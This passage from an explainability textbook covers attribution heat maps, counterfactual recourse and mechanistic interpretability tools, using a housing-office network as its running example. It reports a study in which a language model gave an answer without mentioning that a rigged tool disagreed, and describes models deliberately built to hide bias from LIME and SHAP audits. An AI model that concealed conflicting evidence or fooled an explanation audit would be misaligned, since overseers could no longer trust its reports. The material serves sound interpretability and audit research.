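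A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, too many to list, so a heat map shows their attributions as colours laid over the picture. The same methods produce these attributions. Gradients and integrated gradients give a value for every pixel, while LIME and SHAP usually hide whole patches, because hiding pixels one at a time would take too many runs. For text, the heat map colours words or tokens.

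In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) made heat maps for a commercial language model that sorted pet photographs into cats and dogs, colouring regions red if they pointed to a cat and blue if they pointed to a dog. They did the same for a system that screened résumé summaries for an IT job, colouring words green if they favoured selection and red if they didn't. Outside users of such models can't compute gradients because the supplier keeps the weights private. They could in principle use LIME or SHAP, but by default LIME needs 5,000 extra queries for each explanation and SHAP needs 500.

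Rule of Thumb, the method Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by using only outputs the system has already produced. It fits one simple additive model to them and scores each feature by how much it helps predict the output.

That makes Rule of Thumb fast, but the features it identifies are those that help someone guess the score, which may not be inputs the network used. Rent, for example, is not an input to the housing network, but tenants with higher rents may well have higher incomes, so knowing the rent could help someone guess the score. Because Rule of Thumb can include such features, its explanations can be plausible but unfaithful to the network.

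Baselines matter for images too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggested a black image as the baseline for images and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each token. But integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel measured against a black baseline gets a score of exactly zero, however much the classifier relied on it. This is a serious fault in an X-ray where dark areas carry information. Sarpong and Commey consider the black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image.

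If a heat map highlights the inputs a person would expect, that is only weak evidence that the model relied on them. Rawal and colleagues compared four explanation methods on a model that predicted the outcomes of Indian court appeals. They scored each method by how well it agreed with law students about which passages were important, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. As they note, these scores measure whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to how the model made its prediction.

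### Heat maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of heat maps that do not rely on human opinion. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraws the heat map after each step. A map that stays the same cannot depend on anything the network has learned. The second trains a new network on the training data with its labels shuffled, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network.

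Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. They had looked convincing because outlines tend to coincide with the object in a photograph.

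After the team randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients image still showed the shape of a bird, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled. Someone who looked only at the image could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working model.

Later work made the conclusions about particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier, designed to show people how much each image patch contributes, and found that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. Sarpong and Commey treat the checks as necessary but insufficient, which seems right. Failing one is a good reason to reject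 a heat map for the model and task at hand, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

### Similar people, different explanations

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) considers AI in public decisions such as eligibility for benefits, and objects that two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. An office that has to treat like cases alike would find that hard to defend. Leonelli regards the instability as unavoidable whenever a simple model stands in for a complex one.

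In the housing network, the size of this problem depends on the method. Two tenants each earn €2,000 and owe three months' rent, but one has been at the address for 3.1 years and the other for 2.9. The network recommends approving both, with totals of 1.5 and 1.4. However, h2 is off for the first tenant and on for the second, so the gradient for arrears jumps from −0.5 to −1.5. If the letters reported gradients, a month of arrears would appear to count three times as much for the second tenant. The Shapley value for arrears, measured against the typical applicant, barely changes, from −1.5 to −1.55. An office can measure the problem before sending any letters by changing each input by a plausible recording error and recalculating.

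Sarpong and Commey review studies in which researchers altered a picture too slightly for people to notice and left the prediction almost unchanged, yet made the heat map of influential areas look completely different. LIME and sampled SHAP values also vary between runs because each run draws new random samples. Repeating the run with a different random seed shows how much the ranking of inputs depends on the sampling.

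### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They cared little about differences in the exact values, which are on different scales.

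Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about American defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. Agreement was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and SHAP, applied to patches of each image, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

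Researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either followed a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know which to choose.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on what causes the conflicts. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods use the same settings, including the baseline and what counts as an "absent" input. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or pixels, then comparing baselines, and then measuring the sampling error. A disagreement is worth reporting as a conflict only if it remains after these checks.

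*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method removes features and how it treats features that act in combination. It also searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. In the last row of the earlier table, for example, Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical because the same one of the network's four formulas applies to the tenant, the narrowly approved tenant, and every mixture of the two.

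Some methods still contradict each other. In a diabetes model that Rawal and colleagues examined, being 30 years old raised one patient's predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. Neither result is a mistake, because SHAP measures the effect of changing the age, while Rule of Thumb measures how much knowing the age adds to a guess. A patient who saw both results without that explanation would reasonably distrust them both.

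*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that a single method can also give different attributions for models of different types, even when the models make the same predictions. This matters most to auditors who have no access to the system they are auditing, because they often train a stand-in model on its published outputs and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings, first carried out by the news organisation The Markup, using five stand-ins that were all between 69% and 72% accurate. SHAP's ranking of the features changed from one stand-in to another. A company facing such an audit could reasonably object that the findings describe the auditor's model rather than its own.

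### Attributions that hide a biased feature

People can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that judged real people purely by race or gender, but whose LIME and SHAP explanations ranked harmless features first. In one test on the COMPAS records, LIME ranked a feature other than race first for every defendant, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. This is possible because both methods test a model on artificial people, like the tenant with a negative number of years at the address, and a model can treat them differently from real people.

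Chauhan and colleagues reproduced the result on COMPAS in 2025 and tried a defence, multiplying the LIME and SHAP values for each feature. The combination resisted attack better than either method alone. They acknowledge that this was an easy test, because nobody had yet designed an attack against the combination.

Methods that use only real records are harder to deceive in this way. In ten experiments with manipulated models, Rawal and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception, while Rule of Thumb, one such method, did so in more than 89%. Rule of Thumb therefore resists this attack well, but a high ranking doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, because the method can also flag one that is merely correlated with the output.

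The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that an organisation can present a biased model as fair, even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. A public body buying a system should therefore not accept a supplier's SHAP chart as evidence that race or gender plays no part. It can ask for the model, compare recommendations across groups of real applicants, and check that the version it tested is the version in use.

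### What an attribution cannot establish

The tenant's case showed that a negative attribution for income does not mean that more income would hurt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is complete, in the sense given above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

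Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "a little more income raises the output" and "a little more income lowers it". Each description has a worst-case accuracy, which is the lowest rate of right answers over all models that fit it. By the theorem, the two worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches this limit, because it is right half the time whichever description is true.

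In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's attribution to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline. That difference can be the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's value, so the attribution doesn't show how a small change in the feature would affect the output.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the set of models is rich enough for the curve to bend freely outside that neighbourhood, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size. The theorem concerns the worst case across that set, so attributions may still be useful for some networks. They give the right answer for linear models, and a reader can get the housing network's slopes directly from its four lines without inferring them.

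The difficulty also arises outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

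Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Getting guarantees that hold for any reasonably smooth model can take many runs. One of their examples, with ten features, takes about 20,000. A single run is enough to find out what a raise of €500 would do for one tenant.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the trouble arises even with very simple functions and a single group of correlated features, and that attributing the output to groups of features can avoid it. Grouping also helps when a model combines features. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the effect of arrears and years differently, but both attribute −3.5 to the two together. An official could report that figure without defending an arbitrary split.

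*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows a separate limit of LIME. Even when LIME's weights conflict with a correct intuition about how the world works, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant.

### Choosing a method and recording it

The choice of method and baseline should depend on the question being asked. An engineer who wants to know how the network responds to small changes around one applicant can use the gradient, or LIME with samples close to that applicant if the weights are unavailable. A tenant who asks "why did I score lower than other people?" needs Shapley values with those other people as the baseline. If the question is "Why was I refused when somebody else just got through?", the baseline should be narrowly approved applicants. This is probably the more useful question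 for a refusal letter, because it leaves out differences that didn't decide the outcome. An all-zero baseline is suitable only if zero means something to the person asking. With thousands of pixels or tokens, exact Shapley values are impractical to compute, and integrated gradients with a blurred or neutral baseline are a reasonable substitute once they have passed the randomisation checks.

Running the model again with a specific change shows what that change would do, and comparing the model's results for real people is a better start on finding out whether it discriminates. None of these methods is the right tool for either task.

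Another person can repeat an attribution only if the office writes down the choices behind it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, and their example for a credit model takes one paragraph. It lists the output, the 14 features, a baseline of 1,000 past records and what it means for a feature to be "absent". It also gives the results of the checks and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

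For the refused tenant, the file could read as follows:

- **Model and output:** housing network, with its version number and date; the output explained is z, before the sigmoid.
- **Inputs as recorded:** income 2 (thousands of euros a month), arrears 3 (months), time at address 1 (years).
- **Baseline:** income 3, arrears 0, time at address 5, with a note of who chose these figures and from which applicants.
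- **Method:** exact Shapley values over all six orders; absent features take the baseline's value; no random sampling.
- **Result:** income −1, arrears −2.5, years −1; the sum is −4.5, which matches −0.5 minus 4.
- **Known weakness:** the network combines arrears and years in one hidden unit, so the split between them depends on the method.

With LIME, the file would also need the amount of noise, the width σ, the number of samples, the random seed and the software version. With integrated gradients, it would need the number of steps along the line, because the software approximates the integral with a sum.

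## Stating what would have changed the recommendation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have produced a different output. Such changes are found by running the network again with different inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions, and it has become the usual way to tell people what they could change.

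### Searching for the nearest approval

Training keeps the past records fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting one person's inputs. For an applicant x, they look for the altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f is the network, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one, x′. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The result can depend on where the search begins, so the team started from several random points and kept the best answer, though the others can serve as alternatives.

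The housing network is small enough to solve by hand. Near the refused tenant, z = a − 1.5d + t + 1, which comes to −0.5, so a change has to add at least 0.5. Three changes to a single figure do this:

| Change | New z | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,500 instead of €2,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 years at the address instead of 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two months of arrears instead of three | 1 | 0.73 |

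The last change overshoots because the office counts arrears in whole months.

People can find and use these statements without interpreting h1 or h2. A counterfactual is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs, so anyone who can submit altered applications can find one by trial and error. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that an observer can establish what caused the system's decision directly, by changing the inputs and watching the output. Having the weights makes the search much faster, and Wachter and colleagues used them, but the tenant doesn't need them. Running the system once on the altered input also checks whether a proposed counterfactual is true, including one that a language model has written about its own advice.

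The plain search works badly on photographs. It tends to find pixel changes too slight for people to see. Researchers call these adversarial perturbations and use them to fool image classifiers. Such a change alters the output, but it doesn't explain to a patient why a network flagged their scan.

### Which of the three the tenant hears

All three statements about the tenant are true, so somebody has to choose among them, and that choice may depend on the distance measure without anyone noticing. In the network's units, the changes to income and years tie for smallest at 0.5, and the change to arrears is 1. If the office recorded time in months, the half year would count as 6 and income would come first. If it instead recorded income in euros, the raise would count as 500 and time would come first.

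Wachter and colleagues remove this dependence on units by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MADs among the office's applicants are €500 for income, one month for arrears and two years for time at the address. The distances are then 1, 1 and 0.25, so the letter would mention only the time at the address.

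Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas adding up squared differences favours many small changes. Using unweighted squares and allowing fractions of a month gives a correct answer that is hard to act on, because the nearest approved version of the tenant earns €2,118, owes 2.82 months' rent and has been at the address for 1.12 years.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for the smallest changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7, the unweighted squared distance gave an impossible grade average of 8.4. The MAD-weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3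 to 34.9. For two Black students, the changes also included being white, which is evidence that the network used race but is useless as advice.

Software can exclude such answers by holding race or age fixed, or by letting years at the address only go up. Deciding what counts as a reasonable request is harder. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer in the same job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is clearly better. But an applicant who needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job would rather hear about income. To choose the more useful answer, the lender would have to know a lot about the applicant's life, and Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in prying into people's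 lives to respect their autonomy.

The explainer may also have its own interests. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) models a decision-maker that offers whichever counterfactual benefits it most, even when another would be easier for the person to act on. The housing office, for example, collects a month's rent if the tenant acts on the sentence about arrears, but nothing if the tenant waits half a year.

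Showing more alternatives reduces this power, but each one reveals a little more of the model, and an outsider with enough of them could reconstruct it. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of changes of their own, since they know their circumstances best. The housing office has only three alternatives, which all fit in a short letter, so it would have no good reason to leave any out.

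### Changing the score or changing the situation

Each of the three statements holds only if everything else stays the same, but real actions usually change other things too. Barocas and colleagues note that moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment, so the applicant may be refused again. Suppose the tenant takes a job in another district at €2,500 a month and moves to one of the office's flats there. Years at the address fall to zero and z drops to −1, lower than before the raise. Waiting carries a similar risk, because z falls to −1.5 if the tenant misses one more month's rent during the half year.

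Causal recourse deals with this by recommending actions instead of altered inputs, and by estimating what else each action would change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, distinguish it both from plain counterfactuals and from a stricter version:

- **Counterfactual explanation:** the cheapest altered input x′ for which L̂(x′) = 1.
- **Causal recourse:** the cheapest action a for which P(L̂ = 1 after a) ≥ r.
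- **Improvement-focused causal recourse:** the cheapest action a for which P(L = 1 after a) ≥ r.

L is whether the person actually meets the standard, L̂ is the model's prediction of L, and r is the probability of success the adviser wants. Ordinary causal recourse still aims only to change the prediction, while the improvement-focused version aims to improve the outcome being predicted, which for the tenant is keeping to a payment plan.

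A tenant who borrows a month's rent from a high-interest lender reduces the recorded arrears to two months and raises the score to 0.73. But the tenant still owes the money, and the interest may make them less likely to keep to the plan. Working more hours would probably improve both the score and the tenant's chances of keeping to the plan.

This difference also affects whether the advice keeps working. König and colleagues describe a model that selects applicants for programming jobs and favours those with a master's degree or frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree teaches skills, but free tools can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many refused applicants use these tools, activity no longer indicates skill. The retrained model then gives activity no weight, and people who followed the advice are refused again.

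König and colleagues tested this with data on college students' grades. After the model was retrained, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual or ordinary causal advice fell by nearly 80%, while improvement-focused advice worked as well as before. They had deliberately made the superficial change easier than the real one, so the drop shows how badly advice can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

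Even advice to gain a real qualification can fail. In one constructed example, people who take a degree after a refusal are less self-directed, on average, than those who already had one. Once people who took the degree after a refusal make up 20% of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with their profile. Improvement-focused advice also requires knowing what causes the outcome, and a housing office may have no reliable evidence of what makes tenants keep to their plans. It can at least avoid recommending changes that its staff know are cosmetic.

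### When the model changes before the person acts

Advice can also become outdated because the network changes, even for people who followed it. If the office retrains its network on newer records and the constant in the third line falls from 1 to 0.8, a tenant who has meanwhile reached €2,500 gets z = −0.2 and a second refusal. But a tenant who has paid off a month gets 0.8 and an approval, because that change moved the score well past the threshold.

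*ElliCE* (2026) starts from the observation that banks regularly retrain their models, and searches for changes that would satisfy many models that fit the data almost equally well. Such models can give the same person different recommendations, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, writes the task as

min over x′, max over h in H: loss(h(x′), 1), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ δ

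H is a set of similarly accurate models, c measures how demanding the change is, and δ is the most the person can manage. The loss is lower the closer a model's output is to approval, so the formula gives the change within that limit that has the lowest loss under the model least favourable to it.

Jabbari measured how much extra change this protection requires, using German credit records and 24 linear models. With the total change limited to 2, in units that put all features on a common scale, an applicant could satisfy any one model in 92.5% of cases on average, but a single change satisfied all 24 in only 57.2%. Raising the limit to 5 brought that to at least 99.7%, so people can often get more reliability with more effort.

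The protection may not extend to models outside the set. In a test with 12 small neural networks on the same records and a limit of 3, Jabbari's method found changes that satisfied all 12 in 94% of cases, but only 20% also satisfied all 50 additional networks. An office that tests its advice on a dozen models therefore can't be confident that the advice will work with next year's model.

Gaps in a person's record cause similar problems. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) compared methods designed for robustness with ordinary ones. When one input was missing, the median share of recommendations that worked was 85.6% for the robust methods and 71.3% for the others. When three were missing, the shares fell to 70.3% and 58.9%.

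The threshold can move even when the model stays the same. If the office has money for a fixed number of payment plans and gives them to the highest scorers, every tenant who improves their score pushes the threshold up. In experiments with this kind of limit, Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found that following advice to reach the old threshold took effort and barely raised people's acceptance rate. Higher targets worked better, but because the number of places is fixed, each person who succeeds takes a place from someone else.

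Wachter and colleagues suggested that the organisation either keep the old model for the person's next application or promise the result by contract if the person makes the change in time. Neither remedy requires a better search. The housing office could write, "If you owe no more than two months' rent on 30 June and your income is still at least €2,000, we will approve a plan." This seems the fairest arrangement wherever the office can afford it, because the office, not the tenant, decides when to retrain the model. With a fixed budget, the office can promise only as many plans as it can reserve.

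### Why the form is easy to read, and what it omits

A counterfactual uses an everyday sentence and mentions one or two facts that the reader already knows. Huang and Grote cite psychological research showing that children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events could have gone differently. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court also suggested this form of explanation.

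However, readers tend to infer more than the sentence states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) discusses a loan applicant who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She will probably assume that a larger balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also think that similar applicants would get similar advice. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false.

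Their remedy is a card that states how far the advice extends. One example, for a model trained on old German credit data, advises the applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that any larger sum would also work, that the applicant must not open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the result. The housing office could add to its sentence about income: "Any income above €2,500 would also be enough, provided you owe no more than three months' rent and have been at your address for at least a year." This holds for the network because more income, less debt and more time at the address never lower z.

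Stating a range may itself help people understand the model. The user study in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals giving an interval improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, while those giving a single value did not. In the loan study in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals tended to understand the loan information less well, although six participants called them helpful and easy to read.

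Even a well-worded range leaves out much of what a tenant might want to know. A tenant who reads only about income doesn't learn that the three months of arrears lowered the score, or why the office set its threshold at 0.5 rather than 0.35, which would have let this request through. The sentence also relies on the recorded figures being correct.

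## Reading the network's internal computation

Counterfactuals show how changes to the housing network's input affect its output. An official could read any number of them without learning that the network subtracts years from months, because that happens between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these intermediate steps. Most of this research now concerns language models, whose activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

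### Replacing one activation

The most direct experiment, called activation patching, is to overwrite an activation (one of the network's internal numbers) while the network runs and see what happens to the output. Researchers usually copy the new value from a run on a different input, so the result shows what the network would have recommended if that one number had come from another person's case.

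The two middle runs below copy values into the refused tenant's case from the typical applicant, who served as a baseline for the attributions.

| Run | h1 | h2 | z | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, unchanged | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | Refuse |
| Tenant with the typical applicant's h2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Approve |
| Tenant with the typical applicant's h1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | Approve |
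| Typical applicant, unchanged | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | Approve |

Either replacement flips the recommendation, so neither unit alone is the cause of the refusal. The same two rows also show what happens when a typical applicant is given one of the tenant's values. With the tenant's h2, the applicant has the values 3 and 2, and with the tenant's h1, 0.5 and 0. The network would approve the applicant in both cases, so the refusal requires a low h1 and a high h2 together. An engineer who stopped after one replacement flipped the recommendation would have wrongly reported a single cause.

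The result also depends on whose activations the engineer copies, much as attributions depend on the baseline. The narrowly approved tenant, another of those baselines, has an h1 of 0.5 and an h2 of 1.5. Copying that h1 into the refused tenant's run changes nothing, because the refused tenant's h1 is also 0.5. Copying the h2 brings z to exactly 0 and changes the recommendation to approval, so h2 is the only cause of the refusal when the comparison is with this tenant.

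Any name engineers give h2 is an interpretation that the replacement experiment didn't test. The experiment showed that h2 affects the output, but not what h2 represents. "Arrears" doesn't fit, because h2 is zero for a tenant who owes three months' rent after ten years at the address. "New tenant in debt" fits that case, but a tenant who has lived there for twelve years and owes fourteen months' rent has an h2 of 2, the same as the refused tenant's.

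### Looking for candidates in a large model

A large model has too many activations to overwrite in every combination, so engineers first look for ones worth testing. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict a property of the case, such as whether the applicant is over 60. An engineer trains the probe on cases where the property is known. If it then predicts well on new cases, the activations contain information about that property.

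The network may not use information that a probe can read from its internal values. For example, older tenants tend to have been at their addresses longer, so a probe that reads h1 and h2 could probably predict age better than chance, although age is not an input and no line of the network computes it.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of candidates instead. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions vᵢ, chosen from a long list, with strengths fᵢ. Training minimises

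‖h − Σ fᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Each direction is called a sparse feature. Researchers usually just say "feature", but the network computes a sparse feature, unlike a measured input such as income. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a sparse feature is strongest and labels it.

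*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how far such a label can mislead, using an experiment on GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million weights. The model had to continue sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Munigety ran pairs of sentences that differed only in their names, copied one component at a time from one run to the other, and measured how much of the gap between the two runs each copy recovered. One attention head, a component that moves information between words, recovered 1.02 of the gap by itself, while another had a strongly negative effect. Contributions in a real model like this add up less neatly than in the housing network, where copying the typical applicant's h2 into the refused tenant's run recovers 0.44 of the gap and copying h1 recovers the remaining 0.56.

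Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and found sparse features that responded strongly to one name and much less to the others. Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for its name by only about 0.7, on a scale where the right name led by 3.73 on average, even though the features look like the place where the model stores its answer. Removing fifteen at once left the model correct on 98% of the test sentences. More selective features tended to have less effect. When Munigety tried new wording and new names, the effects on the output weakened substantially, even where the features kept responding as before.

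This result comes from one small model and one grammatical exercise. But an official who saw a chart with the label "ability to pay" highlighted would have the same kind of evidence, and could not tell from the chart whether the recommendation depended on ability to pay.

### The answer 491

An attribution graph connects a network's input to its output through sparse features that were active during one answer. These features are the graph's nodes, and its arrows show gradient-based estimates of how strongly each feature influenced later features and the chosen word.

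In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a graph of this kind to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed. In the graph, sparse features for "ends in 91" were already active as the model processed the question, before the tool ran. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output also fed into the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

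An AI assistant in a housing office could harm a tenant if it looks up their arrears in the rent ledger, gets "two months", but writes "three months" because of a figure in an old letter. A heat map over the documents might show only that both figures influenced the answer. An attribution graph could show which figure determined the answer and at what stage, but it covers only one word of one answer, and its labels are people's guesses based on example passages.

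### Turning activations into sentences

Before drawing the graph, the team had already read a plain-English version of the same story. It came from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The first copy stays as it is and supplies the activations. The second, the activation verbaliser, receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The third, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and h an activation, training minimises

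L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it generates descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better rebuilding more likely. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄, regardless of the description, gives an FVE of 0, and reconstructing the activation perfectly gives 1.

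A verbaliser for the housing network would receive the pair (0.5, 2) and might write "little income left after arrears, and large debts for such a short tenancy". If the reconstructor turned this back into (0.6, 1.8), the squared error would be 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05. But the verbaliser could also write "rent too high for income". If the reconstructor had learned to turn those words into (0.6, 1.8), the error would again be 0.05, even though rent is not an input. The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor recover the numbers, whether or not the text is true or even in English.

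Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely mainly on the first stage of training to keep the text readable. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

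The team also checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, even after training, the text fails to capture between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in the activations. The summaries are also one model's guess at how a model processes text, which introduces biases that the team acknowledges but did not study carefully.

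### Russian answers and a rhyming rabbit

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian before the question mentioned vodka, the apparent trigger. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. In all five conversations the team checked, each with a different answer language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

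This suggested that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The team searched the data and found such examples. This is the most convincing published case because anyone with access to the data can see the faulty examples without relying on what the verbaliser wrote.

Another test is to edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's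 activation at that point. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were muddled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have pushed the model towards that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more frequent, though neither word is a number. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

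### Reading around the inventions

The descriptions also contain plain falsehoods. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such confabulations stayed about as frequent throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions by a few rules:

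- Trust the theme more than the details.
- Give a claim more weight if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.
- Check any claim about the input against the input.
- Confirm an important finding with a method that doesn't use the verbaliser.

They tested the first two on passages where a grader could check each claim. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on rebuilding. Deleting a true claim hurt rebuilding more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

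All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, which someone can check. It may not carry over to claims about what the model was doing with the input, which an explanation needs. In the 491 case, some descriptions referred to deception. Because these appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch with the tool, not planned to mislead anyone. That is a reasonable reading, but an official who found the word "deception" in a file without that context would probably interpret it differently.

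### Could the verbaliser have guessed?

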